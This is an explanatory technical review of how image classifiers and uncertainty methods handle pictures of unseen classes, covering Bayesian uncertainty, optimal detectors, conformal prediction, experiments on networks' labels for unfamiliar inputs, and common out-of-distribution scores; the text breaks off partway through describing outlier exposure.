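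All of these results concern extreme inputs. Multiplying a dog photo by 100 gives numbers that no image file contains, whereas an ostrich photo has ordinary pixel values and perhaps the same grass and sky as many of the pet photos. Experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest that progress on extreme inputs may help little with ordinary photos of new classes. They trained networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered by an algorithm to make the network as confident as possible. For CIFAR-10 networks, this cut average confidence on plain noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and on SVHN from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, whose photos are similar to those in CIFAR-10, it stayed at 76.4%.

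### Bayesian uncertainty on new inputs

Whether a Bayesian method detects the ostrich therefore depends on whether plausible networks disagree about ordinary-looking pictures of new things. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) shows with a thought experiment that Bayesian inference does not guarantee this disagreement, although researchers have widely assumed it. Suppose only two functions, g and h, are possible, they differ at every input, and g generates the data. Once the data have ruled out h, only g remains, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at inputs unlike any in the data.

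Real networks can represent far more than two functions, but the example shows where uncertainty about new inputs has to come from. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over the functions considered plausible before any data arrive, and then gives less weight to those that fit the data badly. Disagreement about a new input can remain only if the prior included functions that fit the data equally well but give different outputs for it.

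Gaussian processes make the point calculable. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions that depends on a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. After one observation at x₁ with noise variance s², the remaining variance at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

Let x₁ = 1, x = 3 and s² = 0.01. The radial basis function kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), lets function values at distant inputs vary almost independently, so the observation at x₁ only reduces the variance at x from 1 to 0.98. The kernel xx′ permits only straight lines through the origin. One point almost determines such a line, so the variance falls from 9 to 0.09. Inference is exact in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

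Henning and colleagues used this connection to study neural networks. An infinitely wide network with a suitable prior over its weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel follows from the architecture, so its uncertainty can be computed exactly. On a toy problem with two clusters of points, uncertainty followed the outline of the data with a radial basis function kernel but not with the kernel of a ReLU network. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like the infinite ones when the researchers sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow method. Bayesian networks can therefore miss unfamiliar inputs even without crude approximation.

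In a longer treatment, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) add that the prior over the weights also matters. With two different priors, the same network fitted the same data well but gave vastly different uncertainty away from that data. D'Angelo and Henning also trained an infinitely wide ReLU model to separate two handwritten digits. Its uncertainty was much lower for the least uncertain Fashion-MNIST clothing picture than for the most uncertain test digit. The two ranges of uncertainty therefore overlap, but this comparison doesn't show how often a detector would go wrong.

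They argue that good generalisation may conflict with noticing new inputs. They fitted periodic data twice, once with the radial basis function kernel and once with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel reduced the error on held-out points from 0.029 to 0.014. Its predictions also stayed certain far outside the range of the data, because a repeating pattern can be extended indefinitely. Similarly, a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photos needs some confidence on other kinds of images to recognise drawings of dogs, and nothing obvious prevents it from also being confident about ostriches.

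Most of these experiments are regressions in one or two dimensions. They are enough to refute a general guarantee, but they do not show that image classifiers in practice agree about unseen animals.

A related difficulty is that epistemic uncertainty usually shrinks as familiar data accumulate. An ostrich is no less foreign to a classifier trained on a million pets than to one trained on a thousand, so a score that tends to zero with more pets can't measure how foreign the ostrich is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection as part of a wider case against classifier-based detection.

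However, epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink as training data grows. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case with two kinds of input. All the training examples are of kind 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. A hidden coin J determines the label of every kind-1 input and has no effect on kind 0. The training examples carry no information about J, so the uncertainty about a kind-1 input's label stays at 1 bit however many training examples there are. The standard formula counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, and a single labelled example of kind 1 would remove it.

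This settles a point that the textbook definition leaves open. Familiar data can remove all the uncertainty about new inputs, as with g and h, or none of it, as with the hidden coin. The outcome depends on what the prior assumes about the link between familiar and new inputs. (Young's case is not quite that of the ostrich, since an input of kind 1 does have a correct label.)

Even a tiny overlap between the two kinds changes the result in principle, though perhaps not in practice. In a noisy version of the construction where one training example in a million is of kind 1, the uncertainty eventually vanishes, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of it remains after 500,000 examples.

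Young also proves that the disagreement within an ensemble can differ from the uncertainty it is supposed to estimate. One example is an ensemble of linear predictors with two input features, one of which is always zero in the training data. Training never changes the weight on that feature, so each member keeps its random starting value. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the members' predictions for an input with a 2 in that feature have a variance of 0.04. Starting values ten times larger give a variance of 4. The disagreement does show that the feature is new, but its size depends on the scale chosen for the starting values. When training instead drives all the members to the same predictor, the disagreement vanishes while the true uncertainty stays positive.

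### The best possible detector

Suppose we knew both the density p_id(x) of familiar inputs and the density p_ood(x) of unfamiliar ones. The best score for telling them apart would be the likelihood ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), according to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics.

A detector that may reject at most 5% of familiar inputs catches the most foreign inputs if it rejects the regions with the highest ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) first and stops when it reaches the 5% limit. Rejecting a small region around x removes familiar inputs in proportion to p_id(x) and foreign inputs in proportion to p_ood(x). Exchanging any rejected region for one with a lower ratio would therefore catch fewer foreign inputs for the same share of familiar inputs rejected.

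For an example with one number per input, let familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let novel data follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The normalising constants cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

x²/2 − (x − 2)²/2 = 2x − 2

| Input x | Density among familiar data | Density among novel data | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | −6 |
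| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 2 |

The inputs −2 and 2 are equally rare among familiar data. But 2 is about seven times more likely among novel data than among familiar data, while −2 is about 400 times more likely among familiar data. An input of −2 is therefore unusual but not novel. A detector that rejects rare inputs treats the two alike and has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the likelihood ratio.

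Rarity can be a much worse signal of novelty. Suppose novel data also have mean 0 but a standard deviation of only 0.1. They cluster where familiar data are densest, so a detector based on low density ranks most of them as more familiar than the familiar data. Its AUROC is 0.06, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

If p_ood is the same everywhere, the likelihood ratio is highest where p_id is lowest, so low density is the best possible score. This assumption isn't neutral, even for someone who knows nothing about the foreign inputs, because it depends on how the inputs are represented. If we replace each x in the example by the share of familiar data below it, familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every input then has the same density, so density can't rank them. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor.

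A well-known case of this kind of failure involves generative models, which learn a density for whole images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained such models on CIFAR-10 photos and found that they assigned higher densities to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Part of their explanation resembles the case of the narrow distribution above. SVHN images vary less than CIFAR-10 images around a similar average, so in a rough statistical sense they lie inside the CIFAR-10 data.

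In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath dispute that diagnosis. A correct density for CIFAR-10 photos should be almost zero on a photo of a house number, since the dataset has no such photos. They therefore consider errors in the learnt density a more plausible cause of the failure than a mismatch between density and novelty, and show that even small errors can cause it. They also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without an assumption about which foreign inputs matter. So a perfect density model might well separate these two datasets, but its density would still not be the best score for every kind of novelty.

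A classifier has even less information for detecting new classes than a generative model does. It is trained to estimate the probability of each label given the image, which does not determine how common the image is. If photos taken at dusk became ten times rarer, the correct label probabilities for each of them would stay the same. An ideal classifier's probabilities could therefore be right for every pet photo and still carry no information about p_id or p_ood. When classifier scores do detect new classes, it is because of how the networks happen to process the new images, which varies across networks and classes.

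### Different tasks, different scores

Researchers often test a new estimate of epistemic uncertainty by checking how well it detects OOD inputs. If the best detector is a ratio of input densities, this test may not measure what the estimate is for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) examined this by comparing OOD detection with three other tasks.

One of these tasks, the regret task, concerns the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect predictor would have avoided. Suppose 60% of people label a blurred photo "dog" and a network assigns "dog" a probability of 90%. With the standard training loss, measured in bits, the network's expected loss is 1.42. A predictor that knew the true proportions would still have an expected loss of 0.97 bits, so the regret is 0.45 bits. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is the expected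 value of this regret under a Bayesian model.

Another is selective prediction, where the model may decline to answer. The last is active learning. Each has its own optimal score.

| Task | Optimal score | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | p_ood(x) / p_id(x) | Densities of the inputs |
| Selective prediction | Total expected loss at x | Noise in the labels and the model's own error |
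| Regret task | Regret at x | The model's own error |
| Active learning (one label) | Expected fall in overall loss after retraining with a label for x | How the new label changes predictions everywhere |

These optima were already known, and Paplhám and colleagues compare them. Their own theorem concerns a model that may decline to answer and must keep both its total loss and its regret within limits. They prove that the best score for this is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with at least half the weight on the epistemic part. Selective prediction and the regret task are the two ends of that range of weights, but OOD detection lies outside it.

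To see whether the differences matter in practice, they ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on each task. Measuring regret requires the true label proportions, so they used datasets with many human labels per image, such as CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos. There the ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by selective prediction, but only 0.18 with the rankings by near-OOD detection and by active learning, and 0.04 with the ranking by far-OOD detection. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

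Random variation between training runs does not explain the disagreement, since two runs of the regret task had a correlation of 0.93. But the weak correlations are imprecise because they are based on only fourteen methods, and they vary with the setting. Under two other loss functions, the correlation between regret and OOD detection on CIFAR-10H ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. On a dataset for estimating age from faces, it was 0.64 for near-OOD inputs and 0.47 for far-OOD inputs.

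Even perfect knowledge of the regret did not help much with active learning. The researchers used the true regret to choose which images to label next. On a collection of datasets that includes plankton and tree species, this typically did no better than random choice, and standard scores such as entropy generally did better. Training on an image with high regret can do little to improve the network's predictions on other images.

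The tasks differ even more for unseen classes. Regret compares a prediction with the true proportions of the available labels, but a photo of an ostrich has no true proportions of "cat" and "dog". Even a perfect estimate of regret on cats and dogs would therefore not determine what score to give an ostrich. A method's success or failure at detecting new classes is also weak evidence of how well it measures epistemic uncertainty in other respects.

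### What familiar data can and cannot guarantee

In practice no one knows p_ood in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that sees only familiar data can come close to the best possible detector. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, comes close for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

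Detecting novel inputs is not learnable in general, partly because the familiar and novel distributions can overlap. Suppose a detector for the normal distributions above must accept 95% of familiar inputs. If the novel data have mean 2, the best rule is to reject everything above 1.64, which accepts 36% of novel inputs. If the novel data have mean −2 instead, the same rule accepts more than 99.9% of them. A rule that rejects both tails accepts 48% in either case. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot use them to determine which rule is best, no matter how much is collected.

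Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is not learnable in some settings without any overlap, when the foreign inputs can be too varied for the set of rules the algorithm chooses from. They find other conditions under which it is learnable, such as when the distributions do not overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules is rich enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so this result offers little reassurance about training sets of realistic size. The more useful lesson is probably that a detector's success depends on assumptions about the foreign inputs, whether or not its designer has stated them.

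Conformal prediction also relies on such assumptions, although its guarantee applies to any classifier, however poor. It needs a set of labelled examples that the classifier has not trained on, say 99 pet photos. For each photo, we compute a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.35. For a new photo, the method then returns every label whose score is at most 0.35, which means every label with a probability of at least 65%.

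This set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. The only assumption is that the new photo is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that all orders of the hundred photos are equally likely. The score of the new photo's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the set includes that label whenever the rank is 90 or lower.

An ostrich is not exchangeable with pets, so the guarantee no longer holds. The answer set can contain only labels from the list, so no threshold can make it correct for the ostrich. With the 92% probability of "dog" from the earlier example, the ostrich's set contains just "dog", which looks as precise as the answer for a clear photo of a spaniel. If ostriches make up a tenth of the photos and the sets for pets are still correct 90% of the time, the overall share of correct sets falls to 81%.

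Sometimes the set is empty. This happens here if the classifier gives 50% to each label. A user could treat an empty set as a warning, but an ostrich is not guaranteed to produce one.

The same ranking idea can give a guarantee for detection. We compute any OOD score for the 99 pets and the new photo, and reject the photo if its score is among the five highest of the hundred. If the photo shows a pet from the same source, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. There is no such guarantee for the share of ostriches that the detector catches, which depends entirely on the score. Using random numbers as scores would also give a 5% chance of a false alarm, but would catch only 5% of the ostriches.

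## Experiments on the labels and confidence given to unseen classes

Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, gave a cat-and-dog classifier pictures from the other eight classes in CIFAR-10 and counted its answers.

### A cat-and-dog network given other classes

Dai trained a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network (one that scans an image with small learnt filters), on only the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. It classified 92.7% of held-out cats and dogs correctly. For most of the other classes, it labelled far more images "cat" than "dog", although Dai had expected a random split. Dai lists only the larger share for each class, so the smaller share in the table is the remainder.

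| Pictures | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Planes | 91.9% | 8.1% |
| Frogs | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| Cars | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Trucks | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Birds | 70.1% | 29.9% |
| Deer | 59.1% | 40.9% |
| Horses | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Random noise | 100.0% | 0.0% |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so cats made up only half of the network's training data, yet it called about 73% of the unfamiliar objects cats. The class nearest to an ostrich is "bird", and the network called 70% of birds cats. Horses were the only class it called mostly dogs. Their shape might explain this, although deer, which have much the same shape, were called cats slightly more often than dogs.

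Dai also trained a network on planes and dogs, and its labels for unseen classes look more sensible. It classified 95.1% of ships, 88.8% of cars and 86.0% of trucks as planes, and 85.6% of horses as dogs. It classified random noise as a plane 99.7% of the time.

Another of Dai's experiments suggests why the choice of training classes matters. Dai altered pictures step by step to maximize the "dog" logit. The pictures filled up with dogs' heads when Dai used the cat-and-dog network, but showed whole dogs, with bodies and legs, when Dai used the plane-and-dog network. Dai guesses that a network learns whatever separates its classes, and that a head is enough to tell a dog from a cat. If so, a ship contains almost nothing that the cat-and-dog network uses, which could explain why its answer looks arbitrary.

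Dai found that a network trained on all ten classes labelled nearly all noise images "bird", even after it was retrained from new random starting weights and with other architectures. Dai therefore suspects that the cause lies in the dataset. The biases, which are constants that a layer adds whatever the input, do not seem to explain the result. They would decide the label if noise activated none of the network's filters, but "bird" did not have the highest bias in the final layer, and the part of the logits that comes from that layer's inputs was not small. Dai also searched the bird pictures for something unusual and found nothing.

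This is a small test, reported in one table of a paper mostly about visualising networks. Dai repeated only the ten-class noise result with retrained networks, so a second cat-and-dog network might well label ships as dogs. Dai also gives no confidence figures, and they can't be inferred from the labels, since a network would label every noise image "cat" whether it gave that class 51% or 99.9% each time.

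### Drift towards a constant guess

An answer close to 50/50 for everything strange is roughly what Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, would expect from a network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs. They propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input at all. They call it the optimal constant solution and define it as the value f that minimises the average training loss

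(1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

where the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss.

The value that a network's output should drift towards on unseen classes depends on the loss used in training. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 30% of the training pictures show cats and the rest show dogs, answering 30% cat and 70% dog every time gives an average loss of 0.61, while answering 50/50 gives 0.69. Under squared error, it is the average label, so a network that estimates dogs' weights should drift towards the average weight in its training set. If the network also outputs a variance, that should drift towards the variance of all the training labels, so its stated margin of error should widen.

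Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with several kinds of shift. They trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into everyday classes, and tested them on sketches and artistic renditions of the same classes. Other tests used corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, blurred faces, skin images from another country, product reviews by other customers, and new subtypes of familiar animals and objects. The models included convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. To measure the shift, the researchers trained a simple separate classifier to tell the test set from the training set. Its score runs from 0.5, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1. As the score rose, the networks' predictions generally moved closer to the constant, whether they were trained with cross-entropy, squared error or a loss with a predicted variance.

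In their explanation, each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds its biases. Training leaves the weights sensitive to the few directions in feature space that familiar inputs mostly occupy. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, so the multiplication shrinks them. For example, a row of weights (1, 0) turns the features (5, 1) into 5 but (1, 5) into only 1, although the two feature vectors have the same length. As later layers repeat this, the part of the signal that depends on the input fades, while each layer adds its biases at full strength. The final output is mostly the accumulated effect of the biases, which happens to lie near the best constant guess.

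Suppose the accumulated biases of a network trained on 30% cats favour "dog" by a logit gap of 0.85, which corresponds to 70% dog. A clear photo of a cat adds 5 to the "cat" side, and the network outputs 98% cat. If the same signal is a tenth as strong, it adds only 0.5 and the output is 41% cat, so the label changes to "dog" without any evidence of a dog in the picture.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photos, the signal in the later layers shrank and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to. Setting the signal to zero at a late layer gave an output close to the best constant. The same trends appeared in a larger ImageNet network. In the networks that predict a variance, the predicted variance grew on strange inputs, so the results can't be explained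 more simply by all outputs getting smaller.

This mechanism may still hold despite Dai's failed check, because Dai compared only the biases of the final layer. Constants from earlier layers also pass through the final weights, so they appear in the part of the logits that seems to depend on the input. However, the mechanism doesn't explain why network after network classified noise as "bird". With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each 10%, so some small, consistent deviation must put "bird" ahead.

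The biases may add up to the best constant guess because networks learn this guess first, before their answers differ between inputs. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They proved it for deep linear networks with biases and saw the same early phase in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Roughly, every training example corrects a bias, whereas a weight learns only from the examples that activate its input. Biases are not strictly necessary, since features common to all inputs can have the same effect. People who learnt a similar task over three days also began by matching the overall frequencies of the answers. These experiments concern early training, so they suggest where the constant comes from but do not establish that it remains at the end of training.

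Kang and colleagues' theory covers a simplified kind of deep ReLU network. When such networks are very deep and wide, each layer's weights come to respond almost entirely to one direction, and features outside that direction shrink nearly to zero. The theorem does not prove that unfamiliar inputs produce such features, so this remains a hypothesis. The final bias also depends only on the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the best constant prediction if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

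They report two exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to fool the network, the features grew larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A second network, which estimated age from faces, gave predictions closer to the constant when they blurred the photos, but further from it when they added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, perhaps because it had learnt to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

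All of these tests except the deliberate alterations concern ordinary covariate shift, and the correct answer was available in every test. The test with new subtypes, such as a type of dog absent from training, comes closest to an unseen class, but the broader label was still correct. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) supports these results, but the correct answer was available there too. By its measure, ImageNet classes lie closer together inside the network when the pictures are artistic renditions. The measure is imperfect, as it sometimes shows greater separation between classes in an untrained network than in a trained one.

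An ordinary classifier still picks a label when its predictions drift towards the class frequencies. Kang and colleagues show that this drift can be useful if networks are instead trained to predict a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for declining, so a network that has drifted all the way to it declines. On four datasets, these networks declined more often as the inputs moved further from the training data, while ordinary classifiers, scored with the same rewards, almost never did.

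### The absence of familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis in 2022 to explain how classifiers detect unseen classes. As Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues summarise it in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024), the networks detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A dog classifier might have one feature that responds to floppy ears and another that responds to a wet nose, and the "dog" logit is a weighted sum of such features. An ostrich activates few of them, so the logit is low. The ostrich's long neck doesn't affect the logit because no feature responds to long necks.

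In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures of the other four classes strongly activated about six. Earlier studies had found that the features of unseen classes are smaller overall and lie nearer the centre of feature space.

The two researchers also tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including birds and dogs, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in photos of the known kinds and noted which features changed. Across 857 photos of the held-out kinds, differences in the highest logit came almost entirely from features that respond to the object and support the class. Training another network with many extra classes made its features more specialised, but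 pictures of unseen classes still activated fewer of them.

The hypothesis predicts that a familiar object will look novel when something hides most of it, and blurring known objects did make them much harder to tell from unseen ones. It also predicts that a photo of a dog beside an ostrich will look familiar, because the dog activates all its usual features.

The network should then classify an unseen animal with familiar parts as one of the animals it was trained on. A fox has pointed ears, a muzzle, fur and four legs, all of which occur in photos of cats and dogs. None of the parts the network detects in those animals is missing, and it may have no feature that responds to whatever makes the animal a fox. It should therefore label the fox with high confidence, probably as a dog. Dai's results for horses fit this prediction loosely, and the results for deer hardly fit it at all.

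Weaker features do not always produce low confidence. Suppose ten active features each add 0.6 to the gap between "dog" and "cat", and the biases are negligible. The gap is then 6 and the confidence is 99.8%. With six active features, the gap is 3.6 and the confidence is still 97.3%. The confidence falls to 65% only when a single feature remains. An unseen class can therefore activate 40% fewer features and still produce a confident error, and the answer gets close to 50/50 only when almost all the features are gone. As features weaken, the same process may well produce confident errors first and then drift towards a constant prediction.

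In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) examined features in more detail, using a vision transformer (a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained on ImageNet. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converted the transformer's features into a much longer list in which only a few entries can be active at once. The entries most active for one class hardly overlapped with those most active for another. Oh and colleagues then fed in wildlife photos of things outside the ImageNet classes. Photos that the transformer labelled "plantpot" activated the main entries for plant pots, but more weakly than photos of real plant pots did, and left the entries for an unrelated class near zero.

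Oh and colleagues conclude that unseen objects get the label of the class whose features they share. This is not very surprising, because the label and the entries come from the same features, so a picture labelled "plantpot" would almost certainly activate features of plant pots. The weakness of the response is more informative. The response is also spread more evenly over the entries than the response to a true member of the class, and *DAVIS* (2026) likewise describes the activations of novel inputs as weaker and more uniform.

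Not every network follows this pattern. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that feature sizes in vision transformers can violate the basic assumptions of detectors that rely on those sizes, and suggests that these detectors may need special training schemes.

### Concepts missing from ImageNet

*Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, on pictures of things that none of their labels cover. The pictures were 100 microscopy images and 100 images of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 labels. With only two, it's hard to tell whether a network favors a label or assigned it by chance.

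| Share of images with the most common label | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rangoli | 22% | 14% |
| Microscopy | 15% | 12% |

The remaining images scattered over many unrelated labels. The five most common labels together covered 37–63% of the images, depending on the concept and network, compared with 89–99% for photos of cats, dogs and cars.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. Ponde and colleagues merged the separate labels for dog breeds, cat breeds and types of car into broad groups before counting. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so the labels for dog photos would also have been scattered if each breed had counted separately. The 22% is also far above the 0.1% that each label would get if the network chose evenly among 1,000, so the labels were inconsistent but not random.

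They also compared features by averaging those of 100 images of each concept into a template, then measuring how far the pattern of features in single images departed from it. Images of rangoli and microscopy departed much further from their own templates than images of cats, dogs or cars did from theirs. Some of this difference may reflect how varied the pictures were. The measure also rescales every image's features to the same total, so it cannot show whether the features were weaker.

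The scatter in the rangoli labels rules out a complete collapse to one constant output, which would give every image the same label. The results for Dai's noise images were consistent with such a collapse. The output for the rangoli may still have drifted partway toward a constant, with nearly equal probabilities and a small remaining signal that decided the label. It is equally possible that the network was confident about each picture for a different reason, such as a flower in one rangoli and a tiled pattern in another. Ponde and colleagues report the labels without the confidence, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations. They call their findings indicative, given the 100 images per concept.

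### Whether distance explains the difference

Both accounts could be right if classes close to the training data produce confident errors, because they share many features with it, and distant classes produce something near the constant guess. The best test would vary the distance from the training data and keep everything else fixed.

Lang and colleagues came close to this with wildlife photos arranged by biological classification. They trained one set of networks on 745 species of birds and another on 1,501 species of insects, starting from random weights so that no earlier training could have included the unseen species. They then tested the networks on unseen species at seven distances from the training species, ranging from species that share a genus with one from training to plants and fungi.

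The new species most closely related to familiar ones were the hardest to tell from them. For new birds from a known genus, the highest logit gave an AUROC of only 0.68. Separation generally improved with distance up to the sixth step, so the highest logit tended to fall as the species became less closely related. Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for when a network mistakes a closely related new species for a known one with high confidence. But their main results measure how well the scores separate familiar species from new ones, and don't show how confident the networks were at each distance or which labels they gave.

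The trend broke at the seventh step, where plants and fungi were harder to detect than other animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that this is because the training photos of birds and insects often had plants in the background. This fits the familiarity hypothesis well, since under that hypothesis detection depends on whether a picture activates learnt features, and a picture of leaves can activate them even though plants are only distantly related to birds.

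They also tried to weaken the trap by discouraging features that related species share. This raised the AUROC for new birds in a known genus from 0.68 to 0.70. However, encouraging shared features also raised it, to 0.69, so the experiment is weak evidence that shared features cause the trap.

Kang and colleagues also varied distance, which they measured by how reliably a classifier can tell two sets of images apart. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the classifier separates the sets perfectly, however strange the images are. Ostriches and random noise might both score close to 1 against a set of pets.

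Results on noise are the main difficulty for any simple rule about distance. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Hein and colleagues trained were, on average, more confident on noise than on CIFAR-100 photos, which are much more similar to the training images. Their predictions were far from the constant guess in both cases.

Hein and colleagues' proof that confidence approaches 100% as inputs are scaled up can be reconciled with a drift towards the constant. Multiplying every pixel by a large number strengthens the signal while keeping it in the directions the weights respond to, so the biases matter less as the number grows. Rotating a digit or adding noise to a photo changes the pattern, which usually weakened the signal in Kang and colleagues' tests. Two inputs equally far from the training data can therefore strengthen or weaken the signal, depending on the direction of the change.

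Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, attribute the conflict to the type of network. They expect outputs to grow without limit when a network predicts a number from a few inputs and has no normalisation (a step that rescales the activations to a standard range). In high-dimensional classifiers, they argue, softmax and normalisation keep the outputs bounded, and the output for inputs far from the training data depends on little more than the biases. But softmax allows outputs of up to 100%, so this bound doesn't rule out the error that needs explaining, in which a network labels an unseen class "dog" with 100% confidence.

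The same objection applies to normalisation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input lies from the training data. In their tests on simple curves, small networks without the layer continued in a straight line beyond the data, while those with it levelled off. The theorem concerns networks that predict numbers under squared error. Even if it carried over to logits, a bound of 10 on the gap between two classes' logits would allow a confidence of 99.995%. The drift also doesn't seem to depend on normalisation, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends with and without it.

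Chance in training also affects how networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) compares 100 small networks that differ only in their random seed, and finds that their predictions outside the training data can vary widely. Some responses are stable, since Dai's noise images were classified as birds after every retraining. But Dai repeated the test only for noise, so it is unknown whether a second cat-and-dog network would also label 72.5% of horses as dogs.

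## Experiments on whether uncertainty methods detect unseen classes

A network that labels every ostrich "dog" could still be safe to use if people could reliably detect the problem from another number computed from the same picture. Researchers have proposed many such numbers, most of them based on the logits, the features, or several networks' predictions for the same picture.

### How the main methods score a picture

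The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the maximum softmax probability max pₖ(x). Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016 as a baseline for later methods. Some researchers instead use the entropy of the same probabilities, which ranks pictures in the same order when there are two classes.

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits zₖ, so other scores use the logits directly. One is the largest logit, max zₖ. Another is the energy,

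E(x) = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

where a higher value marks the picture as more foreign. A spaniel with logits of 6.5 for "cat" and 9.0 for "dog" gets the same 92% confidence as the ostrich with 0.5 and 3.0, but its energy is −9.08 instead of −3.08, so a threshold between the two would separate them.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features f(x). The researcher first computes the mean μ_c of the features for each training class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the smallest value, over all the classes, of

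(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A deviation therefore raises the score more in a direction where familiar pictures vary little. For example, suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25 among pets. A picture 2 units from the nearest class mean along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, while a picture 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16.

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles both give M sets of probabilities for one picture. Their average p̄ is the prediction, and the score may be the entropy of p̄, the mutual information, or the variance of the members' probabilities for a class,

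(1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

If two members give "dog" 90% and 10%, the variance is 0.16.

Evidential networks, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, try to get the same information from a single run. For each of the K classes the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty are then

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ (eₖ + 1)

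The evidence works like a count of past observations. With 18 units for "dog" and none for "cat", the network gives "dog" a probability of 95% with an uncertainty of 0.1. With 9 units for each, it gives both classes 50%, also with an uncertainty of 0.1. With no evidence at all, it still gives both 50%, but with an uncertainty of 1. The output can therefore distinguish a blurred pet from an ostrich, but training on pets alone does not force the network to assign low evidence to both classes when it is shown an ostrich.

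Outlier exposure changes the training and can go with any of the scores above. The researcher adds a set of unrelated pictures x′ and trains the network to be unsure about them, with the loss

average of CE(f(x), y) over familiar pictures + α × average of CE(f(x′), uniform) over outliers

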